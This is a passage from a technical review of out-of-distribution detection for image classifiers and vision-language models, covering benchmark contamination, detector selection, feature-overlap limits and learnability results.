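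They trace the failures to two kinds of evidence, level and sharpness. The level is the highest similarity, max_c ℓ_c. The sharpness is the highest similarity minus the average, max_c ℓ_c − mean_c ℓ_c. Suppose one image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to three class names, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The first matches its best class much more strongly, but both have a sharpness of 0.067. MCM gives them the same score because softmax depends only on the differences between similarities.

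MCM discards the overall level of similarity, which hurts detection when the inliers are bird species. Birds match bird names strongly and most other images don't, so the highest-similarity score misses only 2% of outliers while MCM misses 23%. When the inliers are satellite images, MCM misses 98% of outliers, which is slightly worse than guessing. No phrase fits a satellite image much better than the others, so MCM gives even inliers scores typical of outliers. Measuring how clearly one name stands out works better on ImageNet, where an inlier usually has one clear match among a thousand names.

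The negative labels have a different weakness. NegLabel is supposed to choose words that suit the inliers, but the lists it chose for other datasets shared about 90% of their words with the list for ImageNet. Those words help on ImageNet, where the share of outliers NegLabel misses is 14 percentage points lower than MCM's. On MNIST's handwritten digits, NegLabel misses 69% of outliers, while MCM misses 31%.

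Part of this evidence needs caution because the outliers for most of the 17 datasets came from a shared pool of photographs, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove images that show inlier categories. A photograph of a dog could count as an outlier for a set of dog paintings, even though a detector that accepts it has recognised the subject correctly. The result is weaker on the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST benchmarks, which have their own outlier sets. MCM, NegLabel and three other detectors still miss more than 80% of outliers on at least one of these benchmarks, but the highest-similarity score misses at most 73% on any of them, and a variant of MCM that also examines regions of the image misses at most 68%.

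Changing the model can also change which detector works best. De la Jara and colleagues tested five detectors that don't use negative labels on CLIP and two newer vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. On 7 of 13 inlier sets, the best detector was not the same for all three models. A detector chosen on CLIP may therefore be a poor choice after an upgrade.

The proposed remedy converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among 1,000 unlabelled inliers, then judges each image by whichever percentile most strongly suggests that it is out of distribution. This lowers MCM's miss rate from 82% to 57% on CIFAR-100 and from 60% to 54% on ImageNet-1K. It does not help CSP, the strongest detector on ImageNet-1K, whose miss rate goes from 41.5% to 42.3%. With SigLIP2, it makes MCM worse on both ImageNet benchmarks. The method reduces the harm from choosing a bad detector,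 but it does not lower the best miss rates much where good detectors already exist.

### Controlled comparisons of training

Most comparisons between models change the data, the architecture and the training recipe together. Krumpl and others isolated the effect of the recipe in a 2026 paper at the computer-vision conference WACV. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using eight outlier datasets. No detector was best for all recipes.

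*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that average AUROC in that study rose with classification accuracy from networks trained to resist adversarial attacks up to the original ResNet-50 recipe. It then fell slightly for more accurate networks trained with strong regularisation, such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend pairs of training images. Choosing the most accurate classifier is therefore a reasonable start, but past a certain point the methods that add accuracy can make detection slightly worse.

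Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier examined which properties of a trained network determine which detectors work. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a coarser version of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using three training methods. For each network they measured neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to pack each class's features tightly around the class mean and to spread the means evenly apart.

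Scores based on class means and class boundaries did better in networks with more collapse, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature distribution did better in networks with less. In convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest on near outliers, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive as the outliers grew more distant.

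If the pattern is regular, a user could choose a detector by measuring the network, without any outliers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier fitted a model that uses eight measures of collapse to shortlist detectors. They fitted it on VGG-13 and applied it to a different architecture, ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best available than any single fixed detector did, reducing the average shortfall by 55% to 80%.

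That comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on each list, which a user without outliers can't identify. The shortfall is also measured with a metric that, unlike FPR95, penalises a detector for accepting the classifier's mistakes on inliers as well as for accepting outliers, so the reduction can't be converted into a lower false positive rate.

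## The case that the benchmarks misstate the rate

A third view is that faults in the test sets account for part of the published false positive rates, which the proposals for better scores and broader training both take as accurate. If a set of outliers contains photographs of inlier classes, a detector that accepts those photographs is right, but the evaluation counts each one as a missed outlier. Other faults make detectors look better than they are.

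### Inliers among the outliers

An image is an outlier for ImageNet-1K only if it shows none of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked how well popular outlier sets follow this rule. They drew 400 random images from each set, searched them by eye for ImageNet objects, and excluded unclear cases. In three of the sets, more than half of the remaining images showed an ImageNet class.

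Some of the overlap comes from whole categories. The Places set, a collection of scenes, includes hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. Other categories don't match an ImageNet class but contain individual images that do. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and a photograph of a striped texture may show a zebra. Comparing category names can't find these images. Earlier researchers had removed four overlapping categories from Textures, including honeycomb patterns, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that this only reduced the share of inlier-class images from 25.6% to 20.0%.

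Checking category names also misses some overlaps. Several outlier sets take their categories from ImageNet-21K, which arranges them in the WordNet tree. "Alley cat" is neither above nor below ImageNet-1K's cat classes in that tree, so it looks like a separate category, although an alley cat may well belong to one of them.

### How contamination moves each rate

Let p be the share of inlier-class images in an outlier set, m the share of true outliers that the detector misses, and a the share of inlier-class images that it accepts. The recorded missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance is then

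(1 − p) × m + p × a.

A perfect detector accepts no true outliers (m = 0). But if a fraction p of the images in the outlier test set belong to inlier classes, and the detector accepts 95% of them as it does other inliers, its recorded false positive rate is 0.95p instead of zero.

Contamination can do more damage to the false alarm rate at 95% detection. In SSB-hard, about 42 of every 100 images show an inlier class and 58 are true outliers. A perfect detector catches the 58 easily, but the evaluation demands 95. The threshold has to drop until the detector also flags 37 of the 42 inlier-class images, or 88% of them. If those images score like ordinary inliers, the detector now flags 88% of ordinary inliers too. In general, when p is above 5%, the recorded false alarm rate can't be lower than

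1 − 0.05/p.

The table gives the share of each set that Bitterwolf and colleagues found to be inlier-class images, and the rates a perfect detector would have under these assumptions.

| Outlier set | Source | Inlier-class images | Perfect detector: missed-outlier rate | Perfect detector: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% | 57% | 92% |
| Species | Animals, plants, fungi | 57.0% | 54% | 91% |
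| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% | 51% | 91% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% | 40% | 88% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% | 36% | 87% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% | 30% | 84% |
| 360OpenSet | An earlier ImageNet | 26.9% | 26% | 81% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% | 24% | 80% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% | 19% | 75% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs | 4.9% | 5% | 0% |
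| iNaturalist | Plants | 2.5% | 2% | 0% |

Unlike this perfect detector, real ones reject many of the inlier-class images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tests EVA02-L, a large pretrained classifier, on the full outlier sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned, and reports the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each set. Cleaning lowered the missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance on all eleven sets, from an average of 22.6% to 12.2%. The last column below gives a, calculated from the first formula and the shares in the table above.

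| Outlier set | Missed, full set | Missed, cleaned sample | Inlier-class images accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% | 75% |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% | 59% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% | 46% |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% | 50% |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% | 36% |

These estimates are rough, since the cleaned samples contain only 150 to 235 images and the best detector often differs between the two columns. Even so, EVA02-L clearly accepts far fewer than 95% of the inlier-class images. On the full SSB-hard, its miss rate is below the perfect detector's 40%, which is possible only if it wrongly rejects inliers. Many of these inliers are probably small, partly hidden or unusual examples of their class. EVA02-L also trained on ImageNet-21K, which has separate labels for some of the overlapping categories.

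Contamination therefore penalises detectors for getting better. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognises the oranges, an ImageNet class, and accepts the image with high confidence, which the evaluation counts as an error. The weaker ResNet-50 guesses squirrel monkey with low confidence, rejects the image and is marked correct. When they removed such images from Species, the transformer's missed-outlier rate fell by 25.6 points with the softmax score and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had partly hidden the gap between the two detectors. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the recorded misses contained an ImageNet object.

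But contamination doesn't explain most of the near-OOD rate on an ordinary classifier. Hassan and colleagues found that softmax missed 85% of SSB-hard with a ResNet-50 and that their own method, DAVIS, missed 78%. If both accepted 95% of the inlier-class images in the set, their miss rates on the true outliers would be about 78% and 66%. The improvement would be 12 points instead of seven, which reflects the progress more fairly, but DAVIS would still miss about two thirds of the true outliers.

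### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody could build a clean and difficult outlier set without checking the images by hand. Automatic filtering would need a detector that already solves the problem the set is meant to test. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by checking every image themselves.

They took candidate categories from Species, from collections of food, scenes and household objects, and from the web. They checked each one against WordNet's definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and kept it only if it fitted none of the names of any ImageNet class. The Sumatran orangutan fails this test because ImageNet's orangutan class is also called simply "orangutan", even though the scientific name attached to it refers only to the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal passes because it doesn't belong in ImageNet's sea lion class.

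They then examined each photograph, with a classifier's five best guesses beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 classes. They removed any image in which an ImageNet object was even partly visible or possibly present. They also removed images in which the outlier was missing, such as a photograph of animal tracks. The final set has 5,879 images in 64 categories, 35 of which come from Species.

Clean outliers can still be very hard to detect. The best combination that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, missed an average of 27.5% of the images in each NINCO category when it accepted 95% of inliers. But it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often took for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it took for bagels. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, recognised them 92% of the time, so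 the photographs contain enough information to identify the animal. The average also depends on which categories the set includes. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for challenging and varied ones, because no one can draw a random sample of everything that could be photographed.

### Faults that make detectors look better

Some detectors have low false positive rates partly because their settings were chosen using the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues name four papers that used test images this way, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score. Lee and Kang add that the original Mahalanobis method fits a weight for each layer of the network and refits these weights for each outlier dataset. To pick the right weights, a user would have to know in advance which outliers the detector would encounter.

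Tuning a detector on the same outlier dataset used to test it lowers the measured error only slightly when there is just one setting to tune. Lee and Kang tuned the single constant in the MahaVar score on half of each outlier dataset and tested it on the other half. The missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance was 38.7% on ImageNet-1K and 69.8% on CIFAR-100. When they tuned the constant on the other outlier datasets instead, the rates were two to three points higher, at 40.8% and 73.2%.

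Image processing can also separate inliers from outliers. CIFAR images are 32×32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink larger photographs to use them as outliers. Crude resizing leaves jagged edges, and a detector may respond to these instead of the unfamiliar object. OpenOOD v1.5 excludes two older sets with obvious artefacts, but resizing is hard to avoid. In their CIFAR-100 tests, Lee and Kang resize every outlier image to 32 pixels, which alters photographs of textures and scenes but leaves CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Nobody in these comparisons measured how much resizing contributes to detection on such sets.

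Outlier sets made only of photographs also miss some failures that would matter in use. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. With a ConvNeXt pretrained on ImageNet-21K, ViM beat softmax on NINCO but accepted every black, white and grey image as an inlier, while softmax rejected them all. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the artificial images, and ViM and both Mahalanobis scores each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models.

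### Learning to recognise the dataset

A fitted detector can also succeed by recognising which dataset an image came from. For instance, the iNaturalist outliers are all plants, so a detector fitted on some of them could pass the test largely by detecting plants. It would then be of little use for detecting unfamiliar animals.

Lee and Kang measured this effect with their linear rule on the classifier's features and with several other rules, each fitted in two ways. In the usual design, they fitted the rule on half of an outlier dataset and tested it on the other half. In the hold-out design, they tested on the same images but fitted the rule on outliers from all the other datasets. Any gap between the two results must come from fitting the rule on part of the target dataset.

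The table compares the linear rule on all features with two rules that use only 13 summary measures, such as the nearest class distance and the gap between the top two logits. It shows missed-outlier rates at 95% acceptance, averaged over the ImageNet and CIFAR-100 networks.

| Rule | ImageNet-1K, usual | ImageNet-1K, hold-out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 42% | 42% | 73% | 73% |
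| Linear rule on 13 measures | 33% | 39% | 64% | 75% |
| Neural network on 13 measures | 29% | 39% | 56% | 76% |
| Linear rule on all features | 5% | 35% | 26% | 80% |

Each rule in the table appears to improve on the one above it in the usual design, but in the hold-out design the ImageNet rules improve on VarRatio by at most seven points, and the CIFAR-100 rules are all worse than it.

Ordinary overfitting, in which a rule memorises individual images, can't explain the gap, because both designs test on images the rule has not seen. The number of parameters doesn't explain it either. When Lee and Kang enlarged the rule on the 13 measures from 13 parameters to about 540,000, the AUROC in the usual design rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the hold-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%.

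A second experiment tested what the rules were learning. For each image, Lee and Kang listed the distances to all the class means, both in class order, which shows which classes the image resembles, and sorted by size, which removes that information. On ImageNet, the gap between the two designs was 8.3 points of AUROC with the class-ordered list and 3.1 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, the gaps were 16.8 and 6.8, and the class-ordered list had the larger gap on all 17 networks. A rule that uses the class-ordered list presumably learns which classes a particular outlier dataset lies near, and those classes differ from one outlier dataset to another.

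For linear rules, the size of the effect follows from geometry. Let Δ be the displacement from the average inlier to the average image of the target dataset, in units that account for the spread of the data. Let θ be the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other outlier datasets. The best rule for the target points along Δ, and the best hold-out rule points along the other datasets' average. The difference in how far they separate inliers from outliers, in standard deviations, is

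‖Δ‖ × (1 − cos θ).

If every outlier dataset lay in the same direction from the inliers, θ would be zero and a rule fitted on some datasets would work equally well on the rest. The cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that hide the classes but 0.42 for inputs that reveal them. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps.

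This fault matters most for detectors that learn from outliers. Most of the post-hoc scores in the benchmark comparisons fit at most a constant or two to outliers, so correcting the fault would hardly change their rates. But the fault does weaken claims that a learned combination of scores has cut the rate sharply. More varied outliers help somewhat. The ImageNet gap for the class-ordered list shrank from 13.7 to 8.3 points of AUROC as the number of datasets available for fitting grew from one to four.

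### Outliers from inside ImageNet

If bad labels caused most of the false positive rate, strong detectors should do well on outliers that have been checked by hand. They do on NINCO, where the best detector for EVA02-L misses 17% of the outliers when set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Fi-ImageNet-1K is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because its outliers are also hand-checked but the same model misses 65% of them.

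Rozumnyi and colleagues took these outliers from ImageNet-1K's validation set, whose 50,000 images normally serve as test inliers. Annotators for ReImageNet, another 2026 project, had relabelled the whole set and left 2,597 images without a class. They had marked 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and the rest as uncertain.

Two trained annotators independently reviewed each of the 2,597 images. For each image, they had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. They counted an image as an outlier only if they could name what it showed and could see no ImageNet object anywhere in it. When they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree. In one example, an image originally labeled electric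 ray shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish.

They accepted 655 images as outliers, covering 522 different things. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as belonging to no class, they accepted only 205 as outliers and found an ImageNet object in 197, so people evidently also have trouble telling whether an image is an outlier.

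Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight supervised models with 21 post-hoc detectors each. At 95% acceptance of inliers, the best detector for each model still accepted between 64.4% and 80.2% of the outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1K. The lowest rate was with DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and the highest was with ResNet-50. On NINCO, the same two models missed 18% and 59% of the outliers, respectively. Replacing ResNet-50 with DINOv3-7B therefore removes more than two thirds of the misses on NINCO but only a fifth on Fi-ImageNet-1K. The small size of Fi-ImageNet-1K can't account for this difference, since sampling error with 655 images is less than four points either way at 95% confidence.

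Vision-language models did no better when the scores used only the names of the ImageNet classes. The best detector missed 87.0% of outliers for the smallest CLIP model and 71.8% for SigLIP2-g. Adding names of possible outliers, as NegLabel does, helped, but how much depended on the names. The table shows missed-outlier rates at 95% acceptance.

| Outlier names | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
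|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 72% |
| WordNet words unlike the inlier names | 75% | 69% |
| EOE: 500 outlier categories from a language model | 70% | 65% |
| 20 close relatives of each class, from GPT-5.4 | 59% | 51% |
| The correct names of the 522 outliers | 14% | 6% |

WordNet words help little here because NegLabel picks the ones least like the inliers, while these outliers are close relatives of the inliers. Asking GPT-5.4 for the relatives of each class works better. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' features are good enough and that the list of names is what limits performance. That row needs the same caution as a rule fitted on the target dataset, because it uses the names of the test outliers. It shows that the models can tell a Denison barb from an electric ray when given both names, but nobody can supply names for outliers they haven't thought of.

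Fi-ImageNet-1K is evidence against the claim that clean labels would make the rate low everywhere, but its own rate isn't typical either, because it contains only images that ImageNet's original labellers mistook for one of the 1,000 classes. The classifiers may also have learned to accept such images, since ImageNet's training set was collected in a similar way and probably contains similar mistakes. At the same frequency, about 16,000 of its 1.2 million images would be outliers with inlier labels.

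### Correct flags counted as false alarms

ImageNet tests normally count the 655 outliers as inliers, so correctly flagging one is recorded as a false alarm. The inlier test set from Rozumnyi and colleagues has 48,365 images, excluding the 655 outliers and the 980 ambiguous cases. A threshold that accepts 95% of these images flags about 2,418 of them.

At that threshold, the best detector for DINOv3-7B also flags 35.6% of the 655 outliers, or about 233 images. If the outliers were put back among the inliers, the evaluation would record 2,651 false alarms, of which 9% would be correct flags. For ResNet-50, 130 of the 2,548 recorded false alarms, or 5%, would be correct flags. But this barely changes the false positive rate. If a detector really flags 5.0% of inliers, the recorded rate would be 5.4% with DINOv3-7B and 5.2% with ResNet-50.

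The effect is no larger at the stricter threshold that catches 95% of outliers. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 71% at that threshold on all 50,000 validation images. If it flagged all 655 outliers among them, removing those images would lower the rate to 70.6%. If all 980 ambiguous images were also outliers and were flagged, removing them too would lower the rate to 70.0%.

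## The case that classifiers cannot tell outliers from unusual inliers

Even on clean outlier sets such as Fi-ImageNet-1K, the false positive rate can stay high. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to building detectors from classifiers. Training a network to classify cats and dogs encourages it to learn features that separate cats from dogs, but not features that separate both animals from an airplane. If an airplane shares some of the features the network uses to identify dogs, the network may confidently label it a dog, even though the two look nothing alike.

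The argument appears in two versions. *Position* (2025), published in the ICML proceedings, restricts the claim to supervised classifiers. The extended version has a broader title and adds that density estimation and generative models have fundamental limits of their own. The abstracts are otherwise almost identical.

### What uncertainty and distance measure

A small example shows how both kinds of post-hoc score can fail together. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has learned a single feature u, which averages −1 for cats and 1 for dogs. Its logits are −2u for cat and 2u for dog.

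| Image | u | Largest softmax probability | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.1 |
| Cat and dog in one photograph | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Both scores rank the photograph with two animals as far more suspect than the airplane. Any threshold low enough to catch the airplane also flags that photograph, which is an inlier, and probably many ordinary dogs too. A cleverer formula wouldn't help much, because the airplane's value of u is normal for a dog.

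Uncertainty scores measure doubt about which known class an image belongs to, and distance scores measure how unusual its features are. Li and colleagues argue that neither is the same as the probability that the image comes from a different distribution. That is correct, but a detector using these scores can still make few errors if outliers usually cause doubt about the class or have unusual features.

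### Evidence from trained networks

The overlap is easiest to see in networks with very few classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, which corresponds to an FPR95 of about 93% if the scores follow normal curves with equal variance. In a second experiment, a small network trained on automobiles and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

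A network with a thousand classes has to learn many more features, so these examples probably exaggerate the problem for ImageNet, but it still exists there. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three outlier datasets, the softmax score missed an average of 66.5% of outliers at 95% acceptance, and the other three logit scores missed more than 60%. One of the three datasets, ImageNet-OOD, contains ImageNet-21K images chosen to have no overlap in meaning with the ImageNet-1K classes.

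Ambiguous inliers contribute to the errors. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and human annotators have recorded which ones. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other inliers, which is appropriate because more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as inliers and ImageNet-OOD as outliers, the logit scores had an AUROC of only about 60%, which corresponds to an FPR95 of about 90%.

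Some outliers cause no uncertainty in a classifier. On the "striped" category of the Textures dataset, logit scores did about as well as chance. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because some Textures images contain an ImageNet object, such as a zebra, and a network that recognises the object should accept the image.

The experiments on text have a similar weakness. The inliers are sentence pairs from MultiNLI, and a language model called BART classifies each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. At 95% acceptance, four logit scores missed 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, so they did no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so this is covariate shift, and under the usual rule its sentence pairs aren't outliers. QNLI is a fairer test because it is a different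 task, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. Its miss rates are 83% to 88% in the table of results but above 92% in the main text.

### The limit for any detector that sees only the features

The claim that some errors are unavoidable can be made exact. Let P be the distribution of feature vectors for inliers and Q the distribution for outliers, with densities p and q. A detector that sees only the features amounts to a set A of feature vectors that it flags. Its detection rate is Q(A) and its false alarm rate is P(A). The difference between them is

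Q(A) − P(A) = ∫_A (q − p) ≤ ∫_{q > p} (q − p) = TV(P, Q).

The inequality holds because the integral is largest when A contains exactly the points where q exceeds p. Adding any other point contributes nothing or lowers the total. The maximum, TV(P, Q), is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At a detection rate of 95%, therefore,

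false alarm rate ≥ 0.95 − TV(P, Q).

The missed-outlier rate at 95% acceptance has the same lower limit. A detector that flags 5% of inliers catches at most 0.05 + TV(P, Q) of the outliers, so it misses at least 0.95 − TV(P, Q).

This limit applies to softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and any other score that uses the same features, because they differ only in their choice of the set A. It doesn't apply to scores that also use earlier layers, such as GRAM and DAVIS, because those layers may contain information that the last layer has lost.

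Suppose a detector uses a single feature that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for inliers and mean 2 for outliers. The two densities are equal at 1, halfway between the means. Flagging everything above 1 catches 84.1% of outliers and flags 15.9% of inliers, so the total variation distance is about 0.68. The false alarm rate at 95% detection must then be at least 0.95 − 0.68, or about 27%. The best possible detector has a higher rate, 36%, because it has to lower its threshold to 0.355 to catch 95% of outliers.

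The bound can also be far too optimistic. If a tenth of the outliers have exactly the same features as inliers and the rest are separate, the total variation distance is 0.9 and the bound is 5%, but the actual false alarm rate is 50%, as in the earlier example with the same proportions.

The bound depends on the network as well as on the outliers. The distributions of cat and dog images hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1 and the bound is close to zero. A network can reduce this distance but never increase it, because every set of feature vectors corresponds to the set of images that produce them. The ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks seems to have lost most of the distance between cats and dogs, but a different network could preserve it.

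### Why the right features are hard to choose

Li and colleagues estimate the irreducible error by training a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both inliers and outliers. They test it on held-out images and treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle couldn't clearly separate inliers from outliers using features from any of four networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

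However, a linear classifier is not the best possible detector, and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't. Experiments of this kind can't prove that the total variation distance is small, because each result only shows that the distance is at least the detector's detection rate minus its false alarm rate. They therefore don't establish that the measured error is irreducible.

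Other results suggest that overlap is often a minor cause. Lee and Kang's linear rule, fitted on part of each outlier dataset, missed far fewer outliers than the best score that used no outlier data. Overlapping features can't make a higher miss rate than the fitted rule's unavoidable, so they don't explain most of the errors that ordinary scores make on those datasets.

These errors come from not knowing which features to use, and Li and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to inliers and outliers together. They then computed the Mahalanobis score on the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number worked best. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average across the networks, and closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers.

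A deployed detector has no outliers to select features with, and the best features differ from one kind of outlier to another. Using the 32 components that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting textures and the nature photographs in iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only inliers, but on the vision transformers they performed little better than the plain Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse.

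### Combined scores, ensembles, sample outliers and scale

Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised softmax score, which should catch more outliers if distance and uncertainty fail on different images. The sum beat both scores on Textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM wasn't consistently better than simpler methods either. Combining scores can't help with an outlier like the airplane in the example above, because both of its scores are normal for a dog.

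Ensembles and Bayesian methods use a different kind of uncertainty. They consider many networks that all fit the training data, with parameters θ, and split the total uncertainty about a label y into two parts:

H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ).

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and I(y; θ) measures how much they disagree. This disagreement, called epistemic uncertainty, should be high for unfamiliar images because the training data did not determine how the networks classify them.

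Li and colleagues object that adding inliers to the training set narrows the range of plausible parameters. With unlimited training data, only one set remains plausible, so the disagreement falls to zero for every image, including outliers. They trained a Bayesian last layer on ResNet-18 features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection became worse as the training set grew. But a last layer has few parameters compared with a whole network, so it takes less data to determine them. The predictions of an ensemble of complete networks might still differ on outliers with much larger training sets.

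Outlier Exposure improves detection of new classes, as the OpenOOD results for CIFAR show. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found improvements on most outlier datasets, though not on handwritten digits. Their main objection is that training the network to be uncertain on a wide range of images reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on pictures of the familiar classes that came from other sources or had added corruption. A user who needs the classifier to work with a new camera may lose more from this than they gain from better detection.

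An added class for outliers depends on examples in the same way. In one test, the inlier classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An "anything else" class needs examples that represent what the system will encounter. Li and colleagues consider this requirement unrealistic for self-driving cars, because each surprise is different from the last.

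Larger models with broader training make considerably fewer errors. The table shows the share of outliers missed at 95% acceptance for a ResNet-50 and the largest DINOv2 model. "Best" is the lowest rate among the four logit scores.

| Outliers | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-50, best | DINOv2, softmax | DINOv2, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 77% | 56% | 45% |
| Textures | 66% | 52% | 48% | 33% |

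Li and colleagues emphasise that even with DINOv2's features, the linear oracle fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The remaining error isn't negligible, since an AUROC of 95% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 25% if inlier and outlier scores follow normal curves of equal width. The best ordinary score was still well below the oracle. Scale therefore improves the features, but a detector trained without outliers still can't use them fully.

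### When a detector for all outliers is learnable

Li and colleagues criticise detectors built from classifiers. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) use learning theory to ask a broader question, whether any method could learn from inliers alone to detect every kind of outlier. They define a domain as one distribution of inliers paired with one distribution of outliers. A method receives n inliers and produces a rule for flagging inputs. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if the rule's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as n grows, at a rate that holds for every domain in the collection.

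Detection is not learnable without restrictions on the domains, because inliers and outliers may overlap. In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical and outliers make up a share α of all inputs. Accepting everything then gives an error of α, and flagging everything gives 1 − α. The best choice depends on α, which cannot be estimated from the training set because it contains only inliers, so no single rule can be nearly optimal both when outliers are rare and when they are common.

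Detection can fail even when outliers and inliers don't overlap, because outliers might lie in the tiny gaps between the inliers that the method has seen. If the method accepts inputs in those gaps, it may accept outliers, but if it flags them, it may flag most future inliers. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable in this case for many sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of rules is. For fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable here only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but so many are possible that the guarantee has little practical value.

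*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the negative result to all rules. It also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect rule exists. For domains without overlap, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, this bound is 25%, compared with a 50% error for flagging everything.

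Additional assumptions make detection possible again. The table gives the main results of Garov and Chaudhuri. The last column shows whether one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every domain. All rows assume that inliers and outliers don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable? | With a fixed sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between inliers and outliers | Yes | If the inliers lie in a region of known maximum size |
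| Inliers or outliers have a smooth density, with a known limit on how fast it changes | Yes | If the inliers lie in a region of known maximum size |
| Inliers fill a convex region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Inliers fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

When the gap τ between inliers and outliers is known, a detector can accept every input within a distance τ of some training example and flag the rest. No outlier can be that close to an inlier, so the detector never misses an outlier, and its false alarm rate falls as the training examples cover more of the inliers' region. This is much like nearest-neighbour detection with a fixed radius. But covering that region can take too many examples. Dividing each of 20 dimensions into ten intervals gives 10²⁰ cells, and a typical network has hundreds or thousands of features. The guarantee is only useful if the inliers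 occupy a small part of the feature space.

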